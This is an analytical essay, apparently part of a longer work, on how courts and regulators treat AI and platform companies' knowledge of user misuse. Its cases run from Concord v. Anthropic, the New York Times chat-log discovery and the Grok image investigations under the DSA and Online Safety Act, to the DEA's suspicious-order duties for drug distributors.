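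In October 2025 Lee let the claims proceed in her *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). She held that the allegations about guardrails, if true, meant that Anthropic had actual knowledge of specific infringements by Claude's users. Because this met the stricter standard, she did not need to consider the publishers' four other arguments about knowledge, and she left open whether "reason to know" would have been enough. Anthropic said the allegations were untrue, but a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume that the facts alleged are true.

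The alleged guardrail failures are better evidence than the guardrails themselves or the requests they blocked, since an engineer who reads a chat in which Claude printed a whole song has seen a particular user obtain it. A record of a blocked request is evidence of an attempt at most, because the user does not get the lyrics. A company might also install a guardrail because it foresees a problem, without having seen a single case. Lee did not separate these possibilities. She also accepted the claim that Anthropic became aware of every prompt that triggered a guardrail, without asking whether a person or only software had read it.

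Before the March ruling, Anthropic had agreed to keep its guardrails on its current models and products. Lee treated this agreement as resolving the publishers' request for an injunction over Claude's output. The agreement gave the publishers protection that covered all users without requiring anyone to identify the infringers. The publishers then used the guardrails as evidence that Anthropic knew of particular infringements.

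Lee also allowed the vicarious liability claim, partly because the publishers alleged that Anthropic earned money each time a user requested lyrics and again when its API supplied them. That reasoning fits API customers, who pay by usage, better than subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee, as Cox's customers did.

### Reported copying of news articles

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar cases. The two companies argued that generalized knowledge of possible infringement was not enough to support the claims over users' conduct, but in April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, refused to dismiss them. According to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp*, he found that the news organisations had plausibly alleged constructive, if not actual, knowledge. They had cited reports that the companies' models were giving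 users copyrighted text, and their complaints included more than 100 pages of examples. The Times had also warned the companies before suing.

None of this evidence identified an infringing user, so Stein accepted something close to the generalized knowledge that Lee had found inadequate in March. Stein's circuit had required YouTube to know of particular clips, but that rule determined when a service lost its safe harbor. Stein was deciding whether OpenAI and Microsoft could be liable in the first place.

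News reports and examples in a complaint can put a company on notice that its model will reproduce articles, but they are poor evidence of how often users ask it to, because a reporter or lawyer may have worked hard to obtain each example. Stein also reasoned that infringement was central to the companies' business model because they relied heavily on copyrighted works. That argument concerns how the companies built their models and has little bearing on what they knew about their users.

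The companies compared ChatGPT to the Betamax video recorder. Judge Stein distinguished the two partly because OpenAI had a continuing relationship with its users. The Fourth Circuit had distinguished Cox's internet service from the Betamax on similar grounds.

### Millions of chats as evidence

To find out what ordinary users had received, the news organisations asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. They agreed to start with 20 million. OpenAI then offered to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs and hand over only those, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. Stein upheld her order in January 2026. He found she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright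 litigation*.

In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) had argued that no judge would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. It also said that the plaintiffs' own expert put the prevalence of relevant outputs at 0.001% to 0.006%, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations, so almost everyone whose chats were in the sample had nothing to do with the dispute. But the plaintiffs needed the irrelevant chats to calculate how often relevant outputs occurred, and the full sample also let them look for copying that OpenAI's search might have missed. Anthropic had been less resistant in the *Concord* case, where it offered 5 million prompt-output pairs without filtering them for relevance.

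In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, in sets of 78 million and 10 million. *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, quotes her instruction that the two sides agree on how to protect users' privacy. The logs predate OpenAI's filter for blocking reproduction of copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

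The plaintiffs connected these logs with an internal OpenAI programme called Project Giraffe, which they described as an effort to identify and block infringing outputs, according to *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit* (Moreno, 2026). In a joint filing in July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They alleged that OpenAI had assembled the 78 million conversations by June 2023 and built tools to search such data, yet had told the court it could not readily search its logs for their work. OpenAI replied in August that the news organisations were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (MLex, 2026).

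If the plaintiffs are right, the logs could be evidence of OpenAI's knowledge. The conversations could show that users received copied text, and if OpenAI staff had collected and searched them for copying, the company would struggle to argue that it had never looked. Neither fact would show what the staff found, or whether they learned which users had received copied text.

### Estimating a rate from chat logs

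OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If the sample was random, that implies a rate of 1.2 per million conversations, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.8. At that rate, every billion conversations would contain about 1,200 verbatim outputs, and the plaintiffs say OpenAI has logged tens of billions of conversations.

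The count also depends on what the expert was looking for. The plaintiffs' earlier estimate implied 200 to 1,200 relevant outputs, about 8 to 50 times the 24 verbatim ones. Both figures could be right, because a conversation may be relevant to the lawsuit without containing a word-for-word copy.

More seriously, the sample may not be random. News Plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had replaced about 10% of the conversations originally selected, because it had deleted some and failed to process others. They said this left too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online, where copying might be more common. If the missing tenth contained verbatim text at ten times the rate of the rest, the true rate would be about 2.3 per million, nearly double OpenAI's figure and well outside the interval, which allows for chance but not for bias in how the chats were chosen.

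Collecting more logs does not remove such a bias. If the rate were the same, the 88 million older logs would contain about 106 verbatim outputs, enough to halve the margin of error. But OpenAI argued that these logs were unrepresentative, and they are a poor guide to ChatGPT's current behavior because they predate the filter. They would be more useful for measuring how much the filter reduced copying.

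The plaintiffs asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to declare that its logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. Courts can make such findings against a party that withholds or destroys evidence. Such a finding would settle the dispute over the frequency of copying without a reliable measurement, but it would not identify any user.

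The sample is almost useless for judging an individual. Names were removed, so the 24 outputs could have gone to 24 people or to one, and the average rate is not evidence that any particular user infringed. Most users' conversations are not in the sample, so a user's absence from it is not evidence of innocence. If it covered one conversation in a thousand, a user with ten infringing conversations would have only about a 1% chance of having any of them included.

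If OpenAI could trace one of the 24 outputs to an account, it would have an account-level signal about that user, but it would still need to know why the user wanted the text. Someone who asked for a paragraph to quote in a review might not have infringed any copyright.

### The claims after *Cox*

The Supreme Court's intent test made most of this evidence irrelevant to contributory infringement. OpenAI asked Stein to rule for it on the claim about users, and the Times dropped the claim, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* reports. In August 2026 Stein dismissed with prejudice the news organisations' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by users, so they cannot bring those claims again. The exception was a set of claims by the publisher Ziff Davis about newer models, including GPT-5. The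 court had put those claims on hold, and Stein dismissed them without prejudice, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*.

The Times and the Daily News wanted to replace their claims with new ones against Microsoft. The Times alleged that Microsoft had designed a computing platform specifically to train OpenAI's models and had given OpenAI access to copyrighted works. Under this theory, the infringer was OpenAI rather than ChatGPT's users. Stein refused because the newspapers had not shown good cause for amending their complaints. His ruling therefore does not settle whether such a platform would meet the intent test.

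*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, as of 2 November 2026, the news organisations were waiting for a ruling on whether OpenAI could lawfully train on their articles. The chat logs still matter to that question because OpenAI cites the 24 verbatim outputs as evidence that copying is rare. A prevalence estimate suits this argument because it concerns the model's general behaviour.

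Concord dropped its secondary claims against Anthropic too, so no court decided whether the allegations about guardrails were true. In a second lawsuit, Concord redirected its contributory claim from the company to two of its founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* suggests that Concord wanted to focus on the two men's intent. The new complaint draws on their testimony in a separate case about downloading files from shadow libraries, which are online collections of pirated books. The claim now concerns how Anthropic obtained its data more than what Claude's users did.

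### Early rulings on NVIDIA and X

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) describes two other district court rulings that suggest how much room *Cox* leaves for claims against technology companies. Each judge decided only whether a case could continue, so neither ruling establishes that the company did anything wrong.

In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors sued the chipmaker over a toolkit for building language models. They alleged that NVIDIA gave customers scripts for downloading and preparing The Pile, a dataset that included pirated books. NVIDIA argued that its toolkit, like Cox's internet service, had many lawful uses. In May 2026 the court let the claim proceed because the authors had challenged only the scripts, which plausibly had no lawful use, and not the whole toolkit.

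The outcome of similar cases about chatbots could depend on whether the court examines the whole model or a single feature. A general-purpose model would easily pass the test because it has many lawful uses, but a feature built only to retrieve paywalled articles might fail. In both cases, this route to liability depends on what the company made, so even a detailed record of users' misconduct would add little to the claim.

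In *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, a photographer alleged that X, formerly Twitter, had ignored more than 100 notices about his pictures. The court let the claim proceed on 31 March 2026, six days after *Cox*. It distinguished the two cases in a footnote, noting that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reads the ruling to mean that *Cox* does not protect companies that are wilfully blind to specific infringements.

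A footnote is weak support for that conclusion, which is also hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's rule, since ignoring a notice is neither active encouragement nor a service tailored to infringement. Unlike Cox, X hosted the photographs and could have removed them without closing anyone's account. This makes its alleged inaction harder to excuse, but it is not evidence that X wanted people to infringe.

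### Whether liability discourages monitoring

Lee's two rulings illustrate an objection to basing liability on knowledge. The publishers lost when they could say only that users might ask for lyrics, but succeeded once they alleged that Anthropic had watched for such requests, blocked them and studied the failures. They would have had much less to allege against a company with no guardrails and no research into how users evade them.

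Vicarious liability creates a similar problem because it depends partly on a company's ability to supervise its users. In 2001 a federal appeals court found that the music-sharing service Napster was probably vicariously liable because it ran a central index and could block users. In 2004 the same court cleared Grokster of vicarious liability because its decentralised software gave it no such control, although the Supreme Court later revived the case on other grounds. An AI company that keeps its model on its own servers can update its filters and ban repeat offenders. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download gives up most of that control and so avoids much of the risk of vicarious liability.

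The objection is weaker if the law punishes only companies that fail to act on what they find. Under the test Lee applied, an online service was liable if it knew of specific infringing material, could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, and kept providing access. A company that monitored its users and fixed the problems it found would have a good defence. But no guardrail catches everything, and the publishers treated Anthropic's study of its own failures as proof of knowledge. A careful company might reasonably worry that a jury would do the same.

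*Cox* largely removes this worry for contributory copyright claims. An AI company can now study how users extract lyrics without becoming liable merely because it learned who they were. Its guardrails may even help in court, as Cox's warnings did. But the company can also learn that a particular user extracts a song every day and do nothing about it, and Cox's own record gives reason to doubt that companies will always act without legal pressure. AI companies do face some pressure from claims that they infringe copyright themselves when their models reproduce protected text, but nobody can bring such a claim when a user commits fraud with an entirely original email.

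Another approach would make a company liable if it failed to adopt a reasonable safeguard that would have reduced the harm, as product liability law does for defective designs. For an AI service, a court could consider whether the company filtered prompts and outputs, tested its model for weaknesses and cut off repeat offenders. Under this rule, a company would gain nothing by not knowing about infringement, because failing to monitor for it could be unreasonable. An estimate of how common infringement is would also become useful evidence, since a court could weigh the size of the problem against the cost of a filter.

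Courts would find the rule difficult to apply. AI changes quickly and companies keep much of their work secret, so a judge might struggle to establish which safeguards were feasible when a model came out. Companies might also hesitate to invent new safeguards if courts could later make them compulsory, though this is less of a concern for tools that companies need anyway to detect fraud or hacking. The harder problem is that "reasonable" monitoring could come to mean reading more and more private chats, so courts would have to weigh the loss of privacy against the benefits of any safeguard they required.

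## European duties for a whole service and the Grok image cases

European law already contains versions of the rule that a company must adopt reasonable safeguards. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a platform may be responsible for its users' copyright infringement even if it knows only in general that infringement is happening, if it does too little to stop it. EU and UK statutes now also require online services to assess and reduce illegal use across the whole service. The most prominent test of those statutes for AI concerns Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. People used it to make millions of sexualised images from late December 2025.

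### General knowledge in EU copyright law

The cosmetics company L'Oréal sued eBay in Britain over listings for counterfeits, tester bottles and products intended for sale outside Europe. EU law protected a hosting service from liability for users' material unless it knew the material was illegal or knew of facts that made this apparent. In *L'Oréal v eBay*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2011) ruled that eBay would lose this protection if it knew of facts from which "a diligent economic operator should have realised" that the offers were unlawful (SCL, *L’Oréal v eBay*). A complaint could supply those facts only if it was sufficiently detailed and substantiated (WILMap, *L’Oréal SA and Others v. eBay International AG and Others*).

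This is close to the red-flag test that an American court applied to YouTube a year later. A listing for forty bottles marked "tester, not for sale" might meet the European test, but a survey showing that most of a brand's goods on the site were fake probably would not, because it would not identify particular listings.

eBay could also lose its protection by taking an active role in sales. Osborne Clarke's *But was it worth it?* gives the Court's examples, which were promoting offers and optimising how they appeared. The Court added that national judges could order eBay to prevent future infringements, for example by suspending a seller who had already infringed. They could not order it to monitor everything its users listed.

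Ten years later the Court decided two German cases together. The music producer Frank Peterson had sued YouTube over recordings by the singer Sarah Brightman. The publisher Elsevier had sued Cyando, whose file-hosting service carried copies of its medical books. Both argued that the platforms had themselves communicated the works to the public, which would make them directly liable.

In *YouTube and Cyando*, the CJEU (2021) held that a platform does not do this merely by hosting what users upload, but may do so if it contributes deliberately to the infringement. The European Audiovisual Observatory summarises two ways a court could find that a platform did so. The platform might know that a specific work is illegally available and fail to remove or block it promptly. Or it might know, or have reason to know, in a general sense that users are infringing, and fail to adopt the technical measures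 a reasonably diligent operator in its situation would use.

General knowledge of infringement is not enough to make a platform responsible, but general knowledge combined with inadequate safeguards can be, even if nobody there knew about the claimant's recording. The difficulty that led Judge Cabranes to reject general knowledge in *Viacom v. YouTube* does not arise here, because a company can install a filter, a reporting button or software that compares uploads with copyright owners' files without first knowing which videos infringe. Refusing to measure infringement is a poor defence, because the test includes what a platform ought to know.

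Techdirt reports that the Court kept a stricter test for the hosting protection itself, which a platform loses through knowledge of specific illegal acts. But the protection does not shield a platform that is directly liable because it ignored a general problem.

A platform's safeguards count in its favour. YouTube already had a notification button and other technical measures, and the Court left the German judges to decide whether these measures were adequate. Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube/Cyando* observes that it would have been counterproductive if a platform had lost its protection by taking voluntary measures against infringement. In the *Concord* lawsuit against Anthropic, however, the publishers used the company's guardrails as evidence that it knew about infringement.

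The ruling interprets a phrase in copyright law, so it does not make a platform responsible for fraud or violence on the same basis. It also gives companies little guidance on which measures are adequate for a service of their size.

### Known items and systemic risks

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, covers all kinds of illegal content. Some of its rules concern particular items and users, and others the service as a whole.

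| Article | Trigger | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The service knows of an illegal item | Remove or block it promptly to keep protection from liability |
| 16 | Someone reports an item | Provide an easy reporting system and decide on the report |
| 23 | A user frequently posts manifestly illegal content | Warn the user, then suspend the account for a reasonable period |
| 34 | The Commission has designated the service as very large | Assess systemic risks every year and before launching critical new features |
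| 35 | The assessment identifies a systemic risk | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce it |

Article 16 keeps the diligent-operator standard from *L'Oréal*. A report gives a hosting service actual knowledge if it would let a diligent provider recognise the item as illegal without a detailed legal examination. A vague accusation therefore does not start the period in which the service must remove the item.

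Article 23 improves on Cox's count of copyright notices. A platform must consider how many illegal items a user posted, what share of the user's posts were illegal, how serious the violations were and, where possible, what the user intended. The share matters because a busy account can collect more complaints than a quiet one even if a smaller share of its posts is illegal. If someone frequently submits manifestly unfounded reports, the platform must warn them and then stop processing their reports for a reasonable period.

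Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that a service counts as very large when it reaches about 10% of the EU's population each month, or 45 million people. The Commission can then fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules. The service must assess risks including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being, whether they come from its design or from what people do with it.

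A recent case against Meta shows how these duties apply to a known pattern. The European Commission estimates in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram produced billions of impressions in the EU. Meta had identified this risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged through its first four annual assessments. The Commission objected that Meta had not done enough to detect fake accounts that posted such advertisements in bulk.

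The Commission's suggested remedies include verifying advertisers' identities, training reviewers and exchanging warnings with banks. Verification affects every advertiser, but it also makes scammers easier to find. A service-wide duty can therefore require a company to improve its account-level signals as well as its product. The findings are preliminary, and Meta can still contest them.

The Commission has applied the same duties to a feature that harms people without any user breaking the law. In November 2026 it made preliminary findings about TikTok's recommendation system, which can show someone a long sequence of videos about sadness or body image. Suspending the people who made the videos would not have solved this problem. According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), the Commission thought that TikTok had neither assessed the risk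 adequately nor done enough to reduce it.

Article 8 forbids authorities to impose a general duty to monitor what users transmit or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. This is compatible with Article 34 because a service can assess a risk without inspecting everything. It can use complaints, test a new feature before launch or label a random sample. If 0.5% of a service's posts are illegal, a random sample of 20,000 estimates that rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, however many millions of posts there are.

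Article 35 is harder to reconcile with the ban. One of the Commission's suggestions for Meta was to detect scam advertisements proactively, which a company can hardly do without screening most of its advertisements. Meta may choose another measure, so the Commission has not formally ordered it to monitor everything, but if no other measure works, the suggestion could differ little from an order. The conflict is less serious for paid advertisements than for private conversations with a chatbot. Under Article 7, services that voluntarily search for illegal content in good faith do not lose their protection from liability merely for doing so.

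### Chatbots under the EU rules

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* calls it the first generative AI service in the DSA's strictest tier. According to Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026), the Commission designated ChatGPT because it answers queries partly by searching the web.

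ChatGPT had 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the additional duties, so its first systemic-risk assessment was not yet due at the start of that month. Grok has been subject to these duties for longer where it is part of X, because X is a designated platform. The Commission has not designated Claude or the standalone Grok app.

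Because ChatGPT is labelled a "search engine", OpenAI must assess how people misuse it overall. Article 23, the Act's rule on suspending frequent offenders, covers platforms that spread users' content to the public, so it does not obviously apply to ChatGPT's private conversations. Cox, by contrast, had a rule about repeat infringers but no duty to reduce infringement on its network as a whole.

Companies' public reports under the DSA mostly describe their own enforcement. They cover the number of complaints, removals and suspensions, and must include indicators of automated moderation's accuracy. These indicators make the reports more useful than a ban total alone, such as Anthropic's, because readers can use an error rate to judge how many decisions were wrong. The reports do not have to include an estimate of how much illegal use the company missed. Very large services must also give the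 Commission their risk assessments and publish them after an independent audit, so the public will not see OpenAI's first assessment immediately.

The EU's AI Act regulates the models themselves. In July 2025 independent experts completed a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can use to show they comply with the Act. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

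Signatories to the code agree to keep gathering evidence about a model's risks after release. The code suggests using user reports, bug bounties, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and information about breaches of the developer's usage rules and the incidents that follow. If the evidence undermines the developer's earlier assessment, the developer must revise it and may need stronger safeguards. Developers must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI.

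The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to regulators when a model may have contributed to them. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. These reports cover individual events, while the monitoring is meant to reveal patterns across many users. The code does not set a rate of misuse at which a developer must change or withdraw a model, so that decision depends largely on the limits each company sets in its own safety framework.

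### Counting the Grok images

In late December 2025 X made it easy for users to alter photographs with Grok. Many people replied to somebody else's picture asking Grok to undress the person or put them in a bikini, and Grok posted the result publicly. The victims included children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit group that had often criticised X, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted on X over 11 days, beginning on 29 December. It classified them with the help of an AI tool and scaled up the results. CCDH estimated that Grok had generated three million sexualised images of women and children in that period (LexisNexis, 2026). About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

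Three million out of 4.6 million is about 65%. With a sample this large, the margin of error from chance is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on about 100 sampled images, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of "sexualised" matters far more than the sample size. CCDH included realistic images of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. It did not examine the requests, so it could not say how many images altered a real person's photograph without consent. The New York Times separately estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images of women among 4.4 million posts over nine days, or 41%. The gap between 41% and 65% is much too large to be chance, and probably reflects differences in what the researchers counted and how.

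Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes the figure for children as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates CCDH's finding, which is an estimate, not a minimum, and depends on how old people looked and on a definition broader than the law's. But even the low end of CCDH's range would be about 1,700 sexualised images of apparent children a day.

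### From warnings to limits on the feature

X first addressed the people making the requests. At the start of January its safety account warned that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as users who uploaded such content, as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The company said it removed illegal material and permanently suspended accounts. On 7 January Grok was still producing sexualised images of famous women and minors, according to Jaruszewski's *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (2026).

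On 9 January X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then use the feature, and their payment details made them easier to trace, but they could still request the same images. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and that block applied to subscribers too.

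The company said that Grok made images only when users asked for them and would refuse to produce anything illegal. Musk said that unusual prompts might sometimes defeat its safeguards, and that the company fixed such bugs immediately. He also said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had generated. CCDH's count does not directly contradict him, because a child in underwear or a bikini could qualify as sexualised without being naked. His explanation about unusual prompts is less convincing for the images of adults, because a plain request for a bikini worked without any trick.

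Reuters found that even after the later limits, Grok still generated sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

### The investigations by Ofcom and the European Commission

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. The UK's Online Safety Act requires services where users encounter one another's content to assess the risk of illegal material, take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering the most serious kinds, and remove illegal material swiftly once aware of it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) puts the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

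In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok with accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), so Ofcom did not rely only on X's records. Such tests can show what the product will do for an ordinary user, but not how often real users ask for it.

The Act has a large gap for chatbots. Its duties on illegal content cover material that users share with one another or find through a search, but not an image that a chatbot makes privately for one person. Ofcom (2026) said in a February update that it therefore could not investigate illegal images made with the standalone Grok service. It could consider only whether that service used adequate age checks for pornography. The same image from the same model could fall under quite different rules depending on whether it appeared on X.

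In October Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to illegal content and the handling of complaints about it. Ofcom had found that some unverified accounts could see pornography that X was supposed to restrict to adults, and X changed its systems. Ofcom said this fault was not directly related to the Grok reports. It had not yet decided whether X broke the law over Grok's images, and promised another update before the end of the year.

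In a separate matter, X promised in May to review suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average and to assess 85% of what users report within 48 hours, according to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026). X's first quarterly report showed that it had met the agreed speed targets, but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively it removed the content.

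The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. The two main questions in its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), are whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment before launching features with a critical impact. The Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised", but it still has to prove that X failed in its duties.

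Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk and described the controls as managed. An image editor that anyone could use on a stranger's photograph called for a new assessment, even if the low rating might have been defensible for a site that only hosted users' uploads. After examining the companies' legal and technical links, Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system that the reports should have covered, though X might argue that it is a separate service.

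By 3 December 2026 the Commission had not reached a decision. It had already fined X €120 million under the DSA, but for breaching transparency rules, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. A separate EU ban on AI tools for "nudification" began to apply in the week of 3 December. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule before it had enforced the existing ones.

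### When a rate justifies changing the product

X had account-level signals. Many of the requests were public replies, so the company could see which account had asked for an image and whose photograph it had used. If reviewers spent ten seconds on each of the 4.6 million images, about 150 people working eight-hour days could have kept up. Adding them would have greatly enlarged xAI's safety team, which Vergnolle says reportedly had only two or three members for most of 2025, but the expense would have been feasible.

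The main weakness of acting only against accounts was that, by the time a reviewer suspended the user, Grok had already published the picture and other people could have copied it. A suspension might deter the next request, but blocking the feature could prevent the image from being made.

Such a block also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose it refuses a certain type of request, and a share *p* of those requests are misuse. Let *h* be the average harm that the block prevents when it refuses a misuser, and *c* the average cost when it refuses someone with a lawful purpose. The block does more good than harm if

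*ph* > (1 − *p*)*c*

or, equivalently, if *h*/*c* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. When 10% of the requests are misuse, the harm from a successful misuse must be more than nine times the cost of a wrongful refusal. When 0.1% are misuse, it must be more than 999 times as great.

Nobody has published *p* for requests to put real people in revealing clothes. CCDH's 65% can't be used for it, because that figure is the share of images that were sexualised, with or without consent. Even a *p* of 10% would probably have justified the block, because the lawful user loses an edited holiday photograph, while the victim may face a humiliating picture that strangers can copy indefinitely. For sexualised images of children, there is almost no lawful use to protect, so a very low *p* would be enough, and the main drawback of a block would be mistakes about age.

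The calculation assumes that misusers give up once blocked. If half would make the same picture with another tool, the block prevents only half as much harm and the required ratio doubles. But Grok was unusually convenient, and it posted the picture on the same site as the original photograph, where the victim's friends and colleagues were likely to see it.

A threshold based only on the rate would therefore be a mistake. A provider also needs to consider how serious and reversible the harm is, how much lawful use a restriction would block, and whether staff could intervene before the harm occurs. In the earlier example, with 10,000 misusers among 10 million accounts, a broad refusal might be unjustified even though the provider knew the rate almost exactly. A narrow refusal that affected few honest users could still be worthwhile.

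Providers still need to act against users after blocking the feature. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime in the UK to create, or ask someone to create, an intimate image of a person without their consent. A user who tries forty different wordings to get an image of the same colleague undressed may eventually find one that works, and a low success rate for such requests across the service would not justify leaving that account open.

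## Suspicious-pattern duties for drug distributors and banks

American drug distributors and banks must act on much weaker evidence than the courts required in *Tiffany* or *Cox*. They must run systems that look for unusual orders or payments, and must report suspicious customers to the government even if they don't know that anyone has broken the law. Several US states have recently begun to require reports from AI developers, but these laws mostly concern disasters and failures of the model, and do not require developers to look for misuse.

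### Unusual drug orders

To convict Direct Sales over its morphine shipments, prosecutors had to show that the company meant to help a corrupt doctor. A distributor today can lose its right to sell controlled drugs without that intent. A federal regulation, 21 C.F.R. 1301.74(b), reproduced by FindLaw, requires it to "design and operate a system" that reveals suspicious orders and to report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) when it discovers them. Suspicious orders include those that are unusual in size or frequency or depart substantially from a normal pattern.

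The regulation requires distributors to run a system to detect suspicious orders, as well as to report the ones they discover. If it required only reporting, a distributor could avoid the duty by never checking its orders.

According to the D.C. Circuit in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017), reporting is a small burden because a distributor only has to supply basic information about the order. DEA can then combine reports from the whole supply chain, so a pharmacy that splits its purchases among five wholesalers might look very odd to DEA even if it looks only slightly odd to each wholesaler.

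### Masters Pharmaceutical's held orders

Masters sold medicines in bulk to pharmacies across the United States. In 2008 the DEA accused it of filling suspicious orders for hydrocodone, an opioid painkiller, from rogue internet pharmacies. Masters settled in 2009, paying $500,000 and promising to build a better compliance system.

The new system had a computer program and a set of instructions for staff. For each controlled drug, the program set each pharmacy's limit at its highest monthly total over the previous six calendar months. If the pharmacy's orders in any 30-day period exceeded that limit, the program held the latest order. It also held an order if the pharmacy was ordering more often than in any of those six months, or at unusual times.

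This test must have flagged many honest pharmacies. If a pharmacy's monthly orders vary at random around a steady average, the newest month has a one-in-seven chance of being higher than the previous six. Among 1,000 such pharmacies, about 143 would exceed their limit for a given drug each month, and checking every 30-day period would flag more. A corrupt pharmacy with huge but steady orders could avoid being flagged, because its own past purchases set its limit.

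Staff were instructed to phone the pharmacy for an explanation of the order and to verify that explanation independently. They also had to obtain a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the latest month and check its file, including notes from any visits. If all this was consistent with a legitimate business, they could ship the order. Otherwise they had to refuse the order and report it to the DEA.

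Hundreds of times, Masters employees neither reported a held order nor did the work needed to clear it. They deleted some orders and reduced others until the program no longer held them, then shipped the reduced amount. They released others without any record of a phone call. One pharmacy said it needed large amounts of oxycodone partly because it served two small nursing homes, and there was no record that Masters had asked for the homes' names or how many residents they had. Employees justified some orders as within the pharmacy's limit, although the program had held them for exceeding it. They filled others "with reservation", so they evidently had doubts they did not report to DEA.

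Masters also had evidence about particular customers that was independent of the program. Englewood Specialty Pharmacy said that controlled drugs made up 30% of its prescriptions, but the pharmacy's own records showed nearly 70%. At another pharmacy, customers paid cash for 85% of controlled-drug prescriptions. A third pharmacy was buying oxycodone for $39 when insurers paid only $32, so it was unclear how it made a profit.

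DEA moved to revoke Masters' registration in 2013. An administrative law judge recommended against it, reasoning that Masters had to report a held order only if staff concluded that the pharmacy was probably diverting drugs to illegal use. She found just one failure under that standard. DEA's acting head rejected her test because suspicion requires far less evidence than a finding of probability. He quoted a dictionary definition under which "inconclusive or slight evidence" is enough.

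### Reporting an order or dispelling the suspicion

The court upheld the revocation. Judge Pillard wrote that orders departing from a six-month trend were unusual in the ordinary sense of the word, so they met the regulation's definition unless staff dispelled the suspicion. Masters argued that its program deliberately held many orders that were not suspicious, and that staff had to review them to tell which were. Pillard replied that this weakened Masters's case, because its staff had routinely failed to do the reviews.

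Under her ruling, a distributor can report the order and decline to fill it without investigating. To ship the order without reporting it, the distributor must first investigate and resolve every red flag. A distributor that has reported an order can still ship it later if an inquiry shows that diversion is unlikely.

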